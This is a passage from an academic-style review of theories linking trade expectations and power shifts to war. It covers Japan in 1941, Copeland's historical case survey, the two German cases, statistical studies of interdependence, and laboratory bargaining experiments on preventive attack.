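Ignorance of Japan's terms does not seem to have been the main obstacle to an agreement. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, so Hull knew that Proposal B was Japan's last offer. He also knew that war was likely if he refused, though not where Japan would attack. As in Powell's account of Britain in 1939, knowing more about the other side did not make an agreement easier.

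Japan's leaders also disagreed among themselves over China. Konoye was willing to make a concession, but Tojo, speaking for the army, was not. Powell's example of a governing faction that gains from war may apply here, since the army had fought in China for four years and would have lost the most prestige by leaving. The conference records are a poor guide to such motives, because officers had strong reason to present the army's interests as the nation's.

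### Rival explanations

Record regards Japanese aggression as the root cause of the war and the embargo as a response to it. This raises the problem of circularity in Copeland's theory. The United States cut off the oil because it correctly suspected that Japan planned to expand into Southeast Asia, so Japan's poor trade prospects in 1941 were largely its own doing. Those prospects help explain why Japan attacked the United States that December, but not why it had already been expanding for ten years.

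Barnhart's account offers an answer to this by tracing the expansion itself to a fear of dependence. The 1936 programme gives some support to both views, because it aimed to secure raw materials and to make Japan the leader of Asia. Roosevelt's offer of access to Indochina's goods is weak evidence that Japan wanted control rather than supplies, because it came only a day before the troops moved in and did not cover oil from the Dutch East Indies.

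Misjudgement is a strong rival explanation. Japan's leaders planned to seize the south, fortify a ring of islands around it, and hold out until the Americans preferred a settlement to a long war. They did not expect to defeat the United States completely. They expected their first attack to prevent an American offensive for 18 months to two years, and they thought Germany would at least dominate continental Europe. Yamamoto warned that to win, Japan would have to march into Washington and dictate peace in the White House.

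American officials made the opposite mistake about Japan. Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, thought no rational Japanese could believe that attacking the United States would end in anything but disaster for Japan. Record argues that this confidence kept the administration from seeing the risks of the embargo.

Japan may also have been wrong to think that it had to fight the United States. Morton suggests that the Americans might have stayed out if Japan had attacked only British and Dutch territory. In a Gallup poll of February 1941, 56 per cent of Americans favoured trying to keep Japan from taking Singapore and the Dutch East Indies, but only 39 per cent were willing to risk war to do so. On this view, the need for oil explains the move south, but the attack on Pearl Harbor also depended on Japan's belief that the United States would intervene.

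Morton thinks Japan's leaders would probably have chosen war even if they had fully understood the risks, because they saw submission as the only alternative. This seems too strong, since the navy minister refused to commit himself in October and several former prime ministers still doubted on 30 November that war was wise. A more realistic view of how the United States would respond might have strengthened the doubters' position.

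Record gives equal weight to pride. He argues that no self-respecting Japanese leader could have given up the empire on American orders, although Konoye was prepared to give up at least part of it for a time. A bargaining model can include pride as a reason for a state to place a low value on a humiliating settlement. If that value is low enough, the state will fight even when its power isn't declining, so pride is an alternative explanation to the commitment problem as well as an additional one.

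Rivalry between the army and the navy also affected the choice of target. The army preferred to attack Malaya first and bypass the Philippines, hoping to delay American entry into the war. The navy objected that American forces in the Philippines would then threaten its supply lines, and preferred to start with the Philippines and advance step by step. The army thought this would give the Allies too much time. They settled on attacking both places at once because only that plan satisfied both services. Yamamoto then won approval for the raid on Pearl Harbor partly by threatening to resign.

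The war in China weakens the claim that outside pressure alone left Japan with no choice. Ending the war would have reduced Japan's need for oil and removed the main American objection to selling Japan oil. Yet in his instructions for the final talks, Togo told his ambassador that China was the one question on which Japan could not yield.

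## Other great-power cases and statistical tests

The Japanese records show how one government reasoned in 1941, but not how often such reasoning leads to war. To find out, Copeland studied two centuries of great-power conflict case by case, and other researchers have run regressions on thousands of pairs of states.

### Copeland's forty case periods

Copeland's 2015 book covers forty "case periods" between 1790 and 1991. In each, two or more great powers moved toward a crisis or war, or ended a long rivalry. He began a new period when the danger of war changed sharply, when the dispute moved to another region, or when events had little to do with what came before. For each period, he asked whether economic interdependence had mattered and, if so, which theories could explain at least part of what the leaders did. He gives the scores in his reply to the reviewers in McAllister and colleagues.

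| Theory | Share of all 40 periods it helps explain | Share of the 30 in which interdependence mattered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade expectations | 65% | 87% |
| Economic realism | 28% | 37% |
| Commercial liberalism | 7% | 10% |

These percentages correspond to 26, 11 and 3 periods. They overlap because Copeland lets two theories explain different parts of the same case. "Economic realism" is his name for the view that dependent states grab what they need whenever they would gain more than they would lose. He thinks it explains Japan's war with China in 1894–95 better than his own theory does. In the other ten periods, including the French Revolutionary Wars, he found that trade had little to do with the conflict.

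Fordham doubts that anyone could do this properly for forty cases. Copeland studied some of them in depth and covered others in a few sentences, which makes the scores hard to check. Copeland replies that most of the cases he covered briefly had nothing to do with trade, and that for those he accepted what historians generally believe.

Fordham also complains that the book never defines a great power. The book counts China as one in the Opium War but not in the Korean War. This matters little to the result, since without the two wars between China and Japan, which Copeland offers to leave out, his theory helps explain 26 of 38 periods, or 68 per cent. How he divides history into periods is a bigger problem for the percentages, because the Cold War supplies eleven of the forty periods and the Napoleonic Wars only one. Copeland says that the Napoleonic Wars fit his theory well and that he counted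 them once to avoid inflating his score.

The most serious objection is to how the survey selected its cases. Suppose 30 pairs of trading states would have fought if they hadn't traded, and trade kept 20 of them at peace. A historian who studies only the 10 wars that happened will find some other cause for each, and may conclude that trade never prevents war. Morelli and Sonno think this bias is particularly unfair to liberal theory, which is mostly about wars that didn't happen.

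Copeland tried to reduce the bias by checking whether tension rose and fell with trade prospects in the years before each crisis, and by including marginal cases that didn't support his theory, such as the Belgian crisis of 1830. But Fordham points out that the periods he examined still all ended in a crisis. Gartzke adds that studying rivals is a poor way to find the causes of peace, because trade may keep states from becoming rivals in the first place. States also become great powers partly by trading, so studying only great powers selects for states that trade.

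The 7 per cent for liberalism is therefore weak evidence against it. The survey better supports the narrower claim that when dependent great powers headed for conflict, their leaders often worried about future access to markets and materials. It can't show how often leaders had the same worry and stayed at peace.

Copeland also concludes that domestic politics was hardly ever the main force behind a war, but Fordham thinks Copeland relies too much on how seldom leaders mentioned it. Domestic politics can decide who the leaders are. In Japan before 1941, for example, assassinations helped produce an uncompromising group of decision-makers, who then had little reason to discuss domestic pressure among themselves.

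### Germany and the British blockade before 1914

Bonfatti and O'Rourke use their model to explain the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany and Britain's decision to join the First World War. They don't claim that it explains how the war began, which they attribute to the dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

They rely on a 1989 book by the historian Avner Offer, who argued that both countries had come to depend on food and raw materials from overseas. Britain had relied on trade since the Industrial Revolution, and Germany came to rely on it as it industrialised. By Offer's figures, 74 per cent of Germany's imports of food and raw materials arrived by sea, directly or indirectly. The British navy could stop most of this trade in a war.

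In 1898 Germany began to build a fleet that could match Britain's in the waters between the two countries. Britain's imports came through some of the same waters, so a German fleet strong enough to prevent a British blockade might also have been able to blockade Britain. As Britain outbuilt Germany, its strategists came to see Germany as the likely enemy. In 1912 Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the Canadian prime minister that there were practically no limits to what Germany might attempt if the British navy were out of the way.

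Some Germans then proposed a European economic bloc with Germany at its centre, which would have made the sea routes less important. Britain also found this unacceptable, because a Germany that dominated the continent would have gained Atlantic ports and become much harder to blockade. Grey believed Britain would then permanently lose control of the sea. Britain therefore had reason to fight if Germany seemed about to destroy France, even though the original quarrel was in the Balkans.

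This account of British policy is fairly convincing, but it leaves Germany's motives less clear. If Germany had mainly feared a blockade, Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model would predict a German attack on Britain or on a supplier of raw materials. The war began instead with an Austrian attack on Serbia, which fits better with the fear of Russian growth that Fearon describes. Copeland gives a third reason, that German leaders had expected since about 1900 to lose access to foreign markets. All three dangers were growing in the same years, so we can't tell from the date of the war which of them mattered most.

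Trade may also have helped to bring the United States into the First World War. In a 2007 article that Copeland discusses in his reply, Fordham compared parts of the country by how much their trade had grown between 1913 and 1916. Regions that gained most from trade with Britain and France were keener to protect it, even at the risk of fighting Germany. Copeland objects that this measures current trade rather than expected trade. He also notes that relations with Germany had improved by the middle of 1916, and that President Wilson accepted war only after Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare and the Zimmermann telegram became public. Even so, Fordham describes a danger that theories about two trading partners leave out, which is that trade with one country can be a reason to fight another that threatens that trade.

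### Germany and Soviet supplies, 1937–1941

Britain's blockade in the First World War made a strong impression on Hitler. In November 1937 he told the heads of the German armed forces that states which lived by foreign trade were militarily weak, because Britain controlled the sea routes. He said Germany should find its raw materials in Europe, next to its territory. Shortly before the war he told a Swiss diplomat, "I need the Ukraine, so that no one will starve us out".

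Germany imported most or all of its bauxite, chromium, copper, iron, lead, nickel, oil, rubber and zinc. It first responded with economic measures, promoting domestic substitutes for imports under government plans of 1934 and 1936 and making trade agreements with Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania. It then took coal, iron ore and heavy industry by annexing Austria and Czechoslovakia in 1938 and 1939.

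The pact with the Soviet Union in August 1939 gave Germany a large supplier that the British navy couldn't reach. Hitler told his commanders that they need not fear a blockade, since the east would send grain, cattle, coal, lead and zinc. In 1940, according to figures from the historian Adam Tooze, the Soviet Union supplied 74 per cent of Germany's imported phosphates, 67 per cent of its imported asbestos and 34 per cent of its oil. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941.

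This case is harder to explain than Japan's, because Germany attacked a supplier that was still selling. Bonfatti and O'Rourke think Hitler wanted to own these resources so that Germany could rival Britain and the United States without depending on a communist enemy. The follower in their model conquers its supplier for much the same reason. The 1940 figures count against any theory based on current trade. For Copeland's theory to explain the invasion, Hitler must have expected Stalin to stop deliveries or to demand too much for them. We can't tell from the figures whether he did.

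The circularity problem is also worst here. Germany needed protection from a blockade mainly because it planned to fight, and Britain imposed one only after Germany had invaded Poland. Hitler was talking about Russian grain and oil in 1931, before he held office, and his racial theories gave him a separate reason to conquer the east. Dependence on imports seems to explain some of his choices, such as the pact and his interest in Ukraine, better than it explains why he wanted a war.

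### Power shifts and trade restrictions without war

Fordham cites Britain and the United States after their crisis of 1895–96 as an example of a case missing from Copeland's survey. The United States had insisted that Britain submit a boundary dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and Britain eventually agreed. The American economy was already larger than Britain's and kept growing faster. Britain was the declining side in a large shift of power but did not attack.

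If Britain stayed at peace because it valued American trade, the case supports liberal theory in a way that Copeland's method can't record. But Britain also traded heavily with Germany in the same years, and relations between them steadily worsened. The comparison suggests that neither trade nor the size of the power shift was enough to decide the outcome. The outcomes more likely differed because of what each rising state could do with its strength. A German fleet in the North Sea threatened Britain's food supply, whereas American growth mostly threatened British influence in the western hemisphere, which Britain could do without. In the bargaining models' terms, Britain could expect a tolerable peace with a stronger United States.

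Several shifts of power during the Cold War didn't lead to war between the main rivals. Maass, another of the reviewers, recounts Copeland's evidence that American leaders took a harder line toward the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945, partly because they feared its potential for growth. The United States was then the only nuclear power for four years, but it let the Soviet Union catch up rather than attack. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union was declining, and its leaders tried to improve relations with the West.

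Trade restrictions didn't cause a direct war either. Gartzke notes that the United States worked hard to stop Western merchants from trading with the Soviet Union. Copeland argues that when Congress disappointed Soviet hopes of more trade between 1972 and 1974, it set off a new round of rivalry that stopped short of war.

Both theories can explain why the Cold War rivals didn't fight, so these cases are less damaging to them than they may seem. In the running example, no shift in power is large enough to cause war once fighting destroys 40 per cent of the prize, and a nuclear war would have destroyed far more than that. The Soviet Union also had most of the raw materials it needed at home, so being cut off from trade would have hurt it less than it hurt Japan. Copeland expects trade prospects to matter little in such cases. The Cold War therefore doesn't help much in choosing between the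 two theories and the simpler view that nuclear weapons kept the peace.

Relations between the United States and China are closer to the dangerous combination, because power is shifting between two countries that depend on each other. The United States has restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China since October 2022. In 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earths, a group of metals used to make magnets for motors and weapons. Each country can therefore hurt the other by refusing to sell, whereas in Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model only the leader can impose a blockade.

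The American chip controls look like a trade cut-off made for one of Copeland's six reasons, fear of the other state's growth. If they slow China down, the United States has less reason to fear the future and so less reason to attack preventively. But they also worsen Chinese leaders' trade prospects, which in Copeland's theory makes an attack by China more likely. In 2017, Gartzke used the two countries as an example of trading partners trying to intimidate each other with threats that trade made possible. The outcome isn't known yet, so the case can't count for or against any of these theories.

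### Measuring interdependence

Statistical studies avoid part of the selection problem by including pairs of states that stayed at peace. *Economic Interdependence* (Barbieri 1996) covers 1870 to 1938 and uses 14,341 dyad-years, each of which is one pair of states in one year. The data include 270 militarised disputes, which range from displays of force to open fighting, and 14 wars, or roughly one dispute for every 50 dyad-years and one war for every thousand.

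Barbieri begins with trade shares, the proportion of each state's total trade that it does with the other. If s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub> are the two shares, she calculates

salience = √(s<sub>A</sub> × s<sub>B</sub>),

symmetry = 1 − |s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>|,

and multiplies them to get interdependence. If A does 40 per cent of its trade with B, and B does 10 per cent of its trade with A, salience is 0.20, symmetry is 0.70 and interdependence is 0.14. Morelli and Sonno report that conflict was more likely in her results when salience or interdependence was high, and less likely when the two states depended on each other equally.

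John Oneal and Bruce Russett reached the opposite conclusion in several studies, including one covering 1950–1985 and another covering 1885–1992. They measured interdependence by dividing the trade between two states by national income, and found that greater interdependence was associated with fewer disputes.

The two measures can rank the same states differently. Suppose two countries each have a national income of 100 and each trade 5 with the same partner. The first trades 10 in total, so the partner accounts for half of its trade, while the second trades 50, so the partner accounts for a tenth. Oneal and Russett would treat the two as equally dependent, but Barbieri would call the first much more dependent. A high trade share is partly a sign that a country trades little with anyone else, and such countries may get into more disputes for other reasons.

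Morelli and Sonno think the choice of measure is the main reason for the disagreement, but their own results suggest that it can't be the whole explanation. They propose a measure called bilateral dependence, which is the total that two countries import from each other divided by the total imports of both. This is an average of the two import shares, weighted by how much each country imports, so it is closer to Barbieri's trade shares than to Oneal and Russett's measure. Yet they find that pairs of countries with higher bilateral dependence have fewer disputes.

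The period may explain the difference. Barbieri's data end in 1938, while much of Morelli and Sonno's evidence comes from after the Second World War. Before 1939 the major powers had empires and often raised tariffs against each other, so a state with one dominant trading partner had more reason to worry about losing it. That would fit Copeland's theory, though changes in alliances and the spread of nuclear weapons after 1945 could also explain the difference.

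### Trade with one partner and trade with the world

Morelli and Sonno developed their measure from *Make Trade Not War?*, a 2008 article by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig. Martin and his co-authors argue that trade between two countries makes them less likely to fight, because both would lose from a conflict. They also argue that trade with the rest of the world makes conflict more likely, because each country then has less to lose from fighting any one partner. Their regressions supported both predictions.

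Growth in trade with the rest of the world can therefore reduce two countries' dependence on each other even if the trade between them stays the same. If each imports 100 a year, including 20 from the other, their bilateral dependence is 40/200, or 0.20. If both then double their imports from all other countries, it falls to 40/360, or about 0.11.

When Morelli and Sonno reran these regressions with their own measure, greater bilateral dependence went with fewer disputes in all four versions, including one with 6,596 observations of neighbouring countries and two with 219,697 observations of all pairs. The effect was weaker for countries that were further apart. In the version with the fullest set of controls, the coefficients are −0.918 on bilateral dependence and +0.128 on its interaction with distance. If distance enters as the natural logarithm of kilometres, as is usual in trade research,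 the effect reaches zero at about 1,300 kilometres. London and Berlin are closer than that, but Tokyo and Washington are nearly 11,000 kilometres apart. These results are therefore better evidence about neighbours than about distant great powers.

Part of the link between trade and peace in these regressions may arise because hostile states avoid trading with each other. Martin and his co-authors used trade figures from four years before each observation, so that a new dispute could not have reduced the trade they counted. This does not help with long disputes such as the Cold War, when hostility had helped keep trade low for much more than four years.

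This bias favours the liberal view, but Copeland's choice of cases works against it. The truth may well lie between his finding that liberal theory hardly ever explains anything and the large peaceful effects of trade in some regressions.

### Indirect measures of expected trade

Shea objects that the regressions in Copeland's book use current trade rather than expected trade. Copeland accepts this but thinks some published measures capture part of what leaders expected, including tariffs, which he treats as a rough proxy. Patrick McDonald found that states with low trade barriers and few state-owned firms were less likely to fight.

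Other researchers have found that trade does more for peace when institutions make it dependable. Michael Mousseau found a stronger effect among countries where contracts are widely used and well enforced, and Håvard Hegre found one among highly developed countries. Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco found that the effect depends on whether the two states are democracies. Copeland explains this by arguing that democracies can better assure each other that they will keep trading. Shea replies that democracy and trade are too closely connected to separate in this way. Copeland points out that the two don't always go together, since democracies sometimes raised high trade barriers against each other, as in the 1930s.

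All these measures describe institutions that could encourage peace for other reasons. Enforceable contracts may give a state better trade prospects, but they may also make its citizens richer and its government more cautious. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) make the related criticism that work on trade expectations doesn't trace what states expect to objective features of the international system.

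The location of oil comes closer to such a feature. Morelli and Sonno used data on neighbouring countries from Morelli's article with Francesco Caselli and Dominic Rohner. They picked out pairs in which only one country had oil and the oil lay fairly close to the border, reasoning that such a pair has more to fear from the future. They then compared pairs by how unequally the two countries relied on imported inputs to make their exports. The table shows the change in the yearly chance of a dispute in which at least one side used force.

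| Neighbouring pairs | Observations | One-sided oil near the border | Coefficient on bilateral dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 11,076 | +7.6 points | −0.003 |
| Those with data on imported inputs | 3,648 | +14.2 points | −0.008 |
| Similar reliance on imported inputs | 2,089 | +6.4 points (not significant) | −0.012 |
| Unequal reliance on imported inputs | 1,559 | +26.6 points | −0.005 (not significant) |

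Oil seems to be more dangerous, and trade less protective, when one country relies on imported inputs much more than the other. Morelli and Sonno regard this as support for Copeland's intuition but call the analysis preliminary. The evidence is stronger for oil than for trade. The last figure for oil has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, but judging by the standard errors, the gap between the last two rows is larger than chance would easily produce. The gap between the two trade coefficients could easily be due to chance, so trade may be about equally protective in both groups.

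Oil deposits don't move when two countries quarrel, so using oil removes much of the circularity in Copeland's theory. But a state might attack a neighbour with oil near the border because the oil is valuable and easy to reach, even if it expected to keep buying it without difficulty. The regressions can't separate that motive from fear of a cut-off.

### Expected power and preventive war

Researchers who study power shifts also have to measure expectations. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to predict each state's future strength and used its predictions as a proxy for leaders' beliefs. They found that when one state's expected chance of winning a future war against another rises, the other becomes more likely to start a war against it.

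This finding directly supports Fearon's argument because it concerns who starts the war as well as whether one occurs. But it describes an average, and Japan in 1941 is an exception if one judges power by industrial growth. A prediction of Japan's future power would have to include its need for imported oil to fit that case.

Preventive wars seem to be a minority of wars. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* classifies about 29 per cent of the 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars, or roughly 23 wars, as pre-emptive or preventive. The share ranges from 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. It was between 15 and 18 per cent from 1815 to 1900, and between 30 and 39 per cent after 1945. Even the highest of these figures, which include pre-emptive wars, is far below the share A. J. P. Taylor claimed for preventive wars alone between 1848 and 1918.

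Preventive wars are hard to study partly because the shift in power that a state feared may never have been likely. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) contains a formal model in which improbable but extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. If that is right, a state may go to war over something that probably wouldn't have happened, and researchers who later look for a large change in power will usually find none. The same article extends an earlier study of pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992, and finds that war was more likely when states had to pay higher interest on their debt.

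Monteiro and Debs say that large and rapid economic shifts are extremely rare. Their rarity may help explain why economic growth doesn't cause more preventive wars, although Krainin's work suggests that slower shifts can also be dangerous if they last long enough.

Wars between leading powers are so rare that Bonfatti and O'Rourke did not attempt a statistical test. To get enough cases, other researchers include smaller states and disputes that fall short of war, as Barbieri did with her 270 disputes and 14 wars. Their results then depend mostly on minor confrontations. A government that sends a patrol boat into disputed waters risks very little, and its reasons may be quite different from those that led Japan to attack the United States.

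## Laboratory experiments with people

Historians can't be certain whether a shift in power caused a war or whether hostile governments caused both. In a laboratory, researchers can pay people to play a bargaining game and randomly choose which players face a commitment problem. If one group then fights more often than the other, the players' own hostility can't be the reason, except by chance. Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) used this method in *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem* to estimate how a commitment problem affects people's bargaining choices.

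### Quek's game

Quek, who also read the Japanese records, turned Fearon's two explanations for war into a game in *Rationalist Experiments on War*. Two players, acting as the leaders of countries A and B, divide a prize of 10 points, each worth 50 cents. A demands a share, and B agrees or goes to war. If B agrees, A becomes stronger and confirms its demand, and B again chooses between agreement and war. A war before A becomes stronger gives each side 5 points, and a war afterward gives A 7 and B 3. In either case, each side then loses 2 points for having fought.

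Quek varied whether A's first demand was binding or open to revision, and whether the players knew their opponent's cost of war or knew only that it lay between 0 and 4.

| A's first demand | Opponent's cost of war | Theory's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding | Known | No war |
| Revisable | Known | War every time |
| Binding | Unknown | Some risk of war |
| Revisable | Unknown | War every time |

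When the costs of fighting are known, B can get 3 points by fighting at once. If A demands 7 of the 10 points and cannot change the demand later, B is left with 3 and accepts. If A can revise its demand, it will ask for 9 after power shifts, because B could then get only 1 by fighting. B foresees this and fights before the shift, while it can still get 3. Quek argues that the same reasoning holds when the costs are unknown.

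When A's demand is binding and A does not know B's cost, A does better on average by gambling. It could safely demand 5, but it would average 5.4 by demanding either 6, with a 20 per cent risk of war, or 7, with a 40 per cent risk. The instructions in fact gave every player a cost of 2, so a B who followed the theory would accept either demand. Two players who both calculated correctly would therefore not fight, even though A would estimate a risk of war.

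In a later round of the game, B could go to war before hearing A's demand. According to the theory, B has no reason to wait if A is free to revise the demand, because B can't use it to predict what A will do later.

The prediction that war is certain when the demand can be revised assumes that A takes everything it can. After the shift, A could get only 5 by fighting, so it would do just as well by accepting an even split. B would also prefer 5 to the 3 it could get from an early war. This is the middle range described earlier, where peace depends on who has more bargaining power. If B thinks A will either split the prize evenly or leave it 1 point, B should wait if the chance of an even split is above one half. Whether B should fight therefore depends on how people behave once they have the advantage.

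### What people do when they grow stronger

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) studied preventive attack in a game played by 470 students in Nanjing. In each of two stages, player A offers player B part of 10 tokens, and B can accept or fight. A can't start a war, so B has no reason to fear a surprise attack. A fight cancels any earlier payment and gives the winner all 20 tokens. In the baseline, each side pays 5 tokens to fight, and B's chance of winning falls from 80 per cent in the first stage to 30 per cent in the second.

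If B fights at once, it can expect 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens. A can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to offer anything in the second, when B could expect only 1 token from a fight and would lose the 10 it had already received. The theory therefore predicts a preventive attack. If B's chance of winning in the first stage is 70 per cent instead, fighting is worth 9 tokens, which A can match.

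Abbink and colleagues ran the baseline and six variations, each for 20 rounds. The last column gives the rate of attack when A offered all 10 tokens at the start.

| Condition | Theory | B attacked in the first stage | After an offer of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | War | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Smaller power shift | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| A can bind itself to a later offer | Peace | 44.3% | not comparable |
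| Players chat before each round | War | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same partner in all rounds | War | 37.4% | 32.5% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | War | 71.8% | 65.2% |

Changing the power shift, A's ability to commit or the cost of fighting moved behaviour in the direction the theory predicts. But reducing the power shift lowered the rate of attack by only about 16 percentage points, whereas the theory predicts a fall from 100 per cent to zero.

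In the baseline, players in A's position offered 8.3 tokens on average before the shift and 0.47 after it. They could announce in advance what they planned to offer later, but these announcements had no measurable effect on B's decision. B therefore faced a real commitment problem and was right to expect very little in the second stage.

Letting A make a binding second offer reduced attacks less than one might expect, partly because many players offered too little. B needed a total of 11 tokens to do as well as by fighting, and A offered less than that in 42 per cent of cases. B attacked after about 60 per cent of these low offers and after 32 per cent of the higher ones. Average earnings for B, the declining side, rose from 10.2 tokens in the baseline to 11.8, while those for A, the rising side, hardly changed, going from 3.7 to 3.6.

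Partial commitment may help even less. In *The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014), 160 students in Argentina played a game in which a ruler can tax what a citizen produces. The ruler's promises were binding with a probability of 0, 0.25 or 0.75. In another condition, only the citizen could make binding promises, so the two could benefit from them only by transferring power from the ruler to the citizen. More commitment led to better joint results on average, even when it required a transfer of power, but only large increases had a significant effect. The game has no shift in military power, so it is more relevant to promises in general than to preventive attack.

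Abbink and colleagues describe a related experiment by Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in which side payments reduced conflict only when they were binding. A later study by Kimbrough and others found that a coin toss could reduce conflict even though the loser was free to fight afterwards. Powell's objection to settling disputes by lottery may therefore matter less to people than in theory.

### When a longer future leads to more fighting

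A longer future helps cooperation in many repeated games, but Fearon's model predicts that it hurts cooperation when one side is growing stronger. Tingley (2011) tested this prediction in *The Dark Side of the Future*.

In Tingley's game, A and B divide a resource worth 1 in every period. A proposes a division, and B accepts or fights. Each side pays 0.2 to fight, and the winner takes the whole resource for as long as the game lasts. A's chance of winning is 30 per cent in the first period and 70 per cent afterwards. After each period, the computer either ends the game or lets it continue, with a known probability δ that plays the part of the discount factor. Fearon's condition for war in the first period is

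δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift and c is B's cost of fighting.

Tingley compared δ = 0.3 with δ = 0.7. When δ is 0.3, the left side is −0.09 and the right side is 0.098, so the theory predicts peace. The game lasts only about 1.4 periods on average, so it will probably end before B weakens. B can expect 0.8 from fighting at once, but an offer of about 0.73 in the first period is enough to prevent war.

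When δ is 0.7, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so B should fight. The game now lasts 3.3 periods on average, which raises the value of an immediate war to 2.13 for B. A can offer the whole resource today, but afterwards A will leave B only 0.24 per period, so peace is worth at most 1.56 to B. Fairness on A's part would help less here than in Quek's game, because even if B received everything above what A could get by fighting, peace would be worth only 1.84 to B, which is still less than war.

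Each version had 36 players. In each session, every player met every other player once, and then they repeated the experiment. If B rejected A's first offer, a war started. The table shows how often this happened.

| First offer to B | Repetition | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any size | First | 55% | 54% |
| Any size | Second | 51% | 63% |
| 0.7 or more | First | 24% | 43% |
| 0.7 or more | Second | 35% | 61% |

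Across all offers, there was no difference at first, and the later difference is weak evidence (p = 0.08, one-sided test). The evidence is much stronger for offers of 0.7 or more, which are the better comparison because B should reject low offers whether or not the game is likely to continue. When δ was 0.3, A's offers averaged only 0.63 in the second repetition, so many of the wars in that version came from offers that B should refuse under the theory as well.

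Tingley's result seems compatible with the lower rate of attack among the fixed partners in Nanjing, because the two games had different rules. The fixed partners in Nanjing started every round with the original balance of power, and a player who lost a fight could respond in the next round. In Tingley's game, the power shift was permanent and a war ended the bargaining. Repeated dealings seem to reduce attacks when both sides will still be able to reward and punish each other. *On the Escalation and De-Escalation of Conflict* (2013) also found that repeated play let some groups avoid fighting altogether, in a game where people chose between producing goods and taking them.

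### Fighting for a future advantage

A longer future can also encourage war between two sides of equal and constant strength. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, studied the possibility Slantchev raised, that both sides must keep spending on arms during peace. The winner of a war no longer needs to arm, so fighting is an investment in future strength.

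An experiment tested this with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Two players share 100 points per round, but each spends 30 on arms, which leaves 20 each if they settle. If either chooses to fight, each has an equal chance of winning. Fighting destroys 30 points, so in the first round the winner gets 40 and the loser gets −30. In every later round the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. Compared with settling, fighting therefore lowers the pair's combined earnings by 30 points in the first round and raises them by 60 in each later round. On average, fighting earns more than settling if the chance of another round is above one third.

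| Chance of another round | Average payoff from settling | Average payoff from fighting | Players who chose to fight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% |

Because one player could start a war alone, about half of the pairs fought when there was no chance of a later round, and 92 per cent fought when the chance was 0.75. In all three sessions, fighting was more common at a chance of 0.5 than at 0. The further increase at 0.75 was significant only in the session where the chance rose as play went on.

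The players made a single choice that applied to the whole game, and the only possible settlement was an equal split. They couldn't offer concessions or agree to reduce their arms. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people will fight to escape the cost of armed peace, but it doesn't test whether bargaining could have prevented the war.

### Why some people keep the peace

In the Nanjing baseline, B accepted more than half of the offers of 10 tokens, although fighting was worth 11 on average. Fighting gave B an 80 per cent chance of ending 15 tokens ahead and a 20 per cent chance of losing 5, so even a mildly cautious person might prefer a certain 10. Fearon's assumptions allow for such caution, so this result doesn't contradict him. But a prediction based on average payoffs will overstate how often people attack when the gain from attacking is small. Caution may also explain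 why a third of the players in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment chose to settle even when fighting paid almost twice as much.

Fairness also mattered. An offer of 10 tokens split the total equally, and when fighting cost 9 tokens, B attacked much less often after an offer of 10 than after a smaller one, even though 7 would have satisfied a B who cared only about money. A learned to offer 10 almost every time, and attacks nearly disappeared in the later rounds. Because B was willing to lose money over an unfair offer, its threat to attack was credible, which it is not in the bargaining models. But people would give up only so much for an equal split, and when fighting cost only 1 token and was worth 15 on average, B attacked after 65 per cent of the offers of 10.

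Some baseline players fought in the second stage, although fighting could only lower their expected earnings. They did so in 11 per cent of the games that reached that stage, almost always when A had offered less than half of the total.

Talking reduced attacks by almost half. Pairs who could chat often agreed that A would pay either 10 tokens at once and nothing later, or 5 in each stage. The second plan required B to trust A, and B attacked after 31 per cent of first offers of 5, compared with 66 per cent when the players couldn't talk. Formal announcements of A's later offer still had little effect on B, so the free conversation seems to have worked in some other way, perhaps by helping the players settle on an equal division. Nearly all the financial benefit went to A, whose average earnings rose from 3.7 to 6.4 tokens.

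Goodwill can't be the whole explanation, because people also fought when the theory predicted peace. With the smaller power shift, B attacked after a quarter of the offers of 10, even though accepting paid more on average and carried no risk. If some players are confused or want to gamble, the attack rate will fall below 100 per cent where the theory predicts war and rise above zero where it predicts peace. Some of the peace in the baseline may therefore be a mistake, like some of the wars in other conditions.

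Experience brought behaviour closer to the theory in several cases. Tingley found larger differences in the second repetition, and B rejected inadequate offers more often in later rounds of the Nanjing baseline. Tingley also ran the game with δ = 0.7 in an undergraduate course, where some students played before a lecture on repeated games and others played after it. Those who played after it were 9 percentage points more likely to reject A's offer, but the margin of error runs from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely.

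### What the games leave out

Players in Nanjing earned about $10 on average, and a typical player in the American experiments earned $17 to $34. Quek argues that small stakes may lead researchers to underestimate the commitment problem, because people trust each other less when a broken promise could get people killed. But a real war would also destroy far more, and a higher cost of fighting nearly eliminated attacks in Nanjing. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger. Nearly all the players were students, while government decisions involve generals and ministers who may have their own interests.

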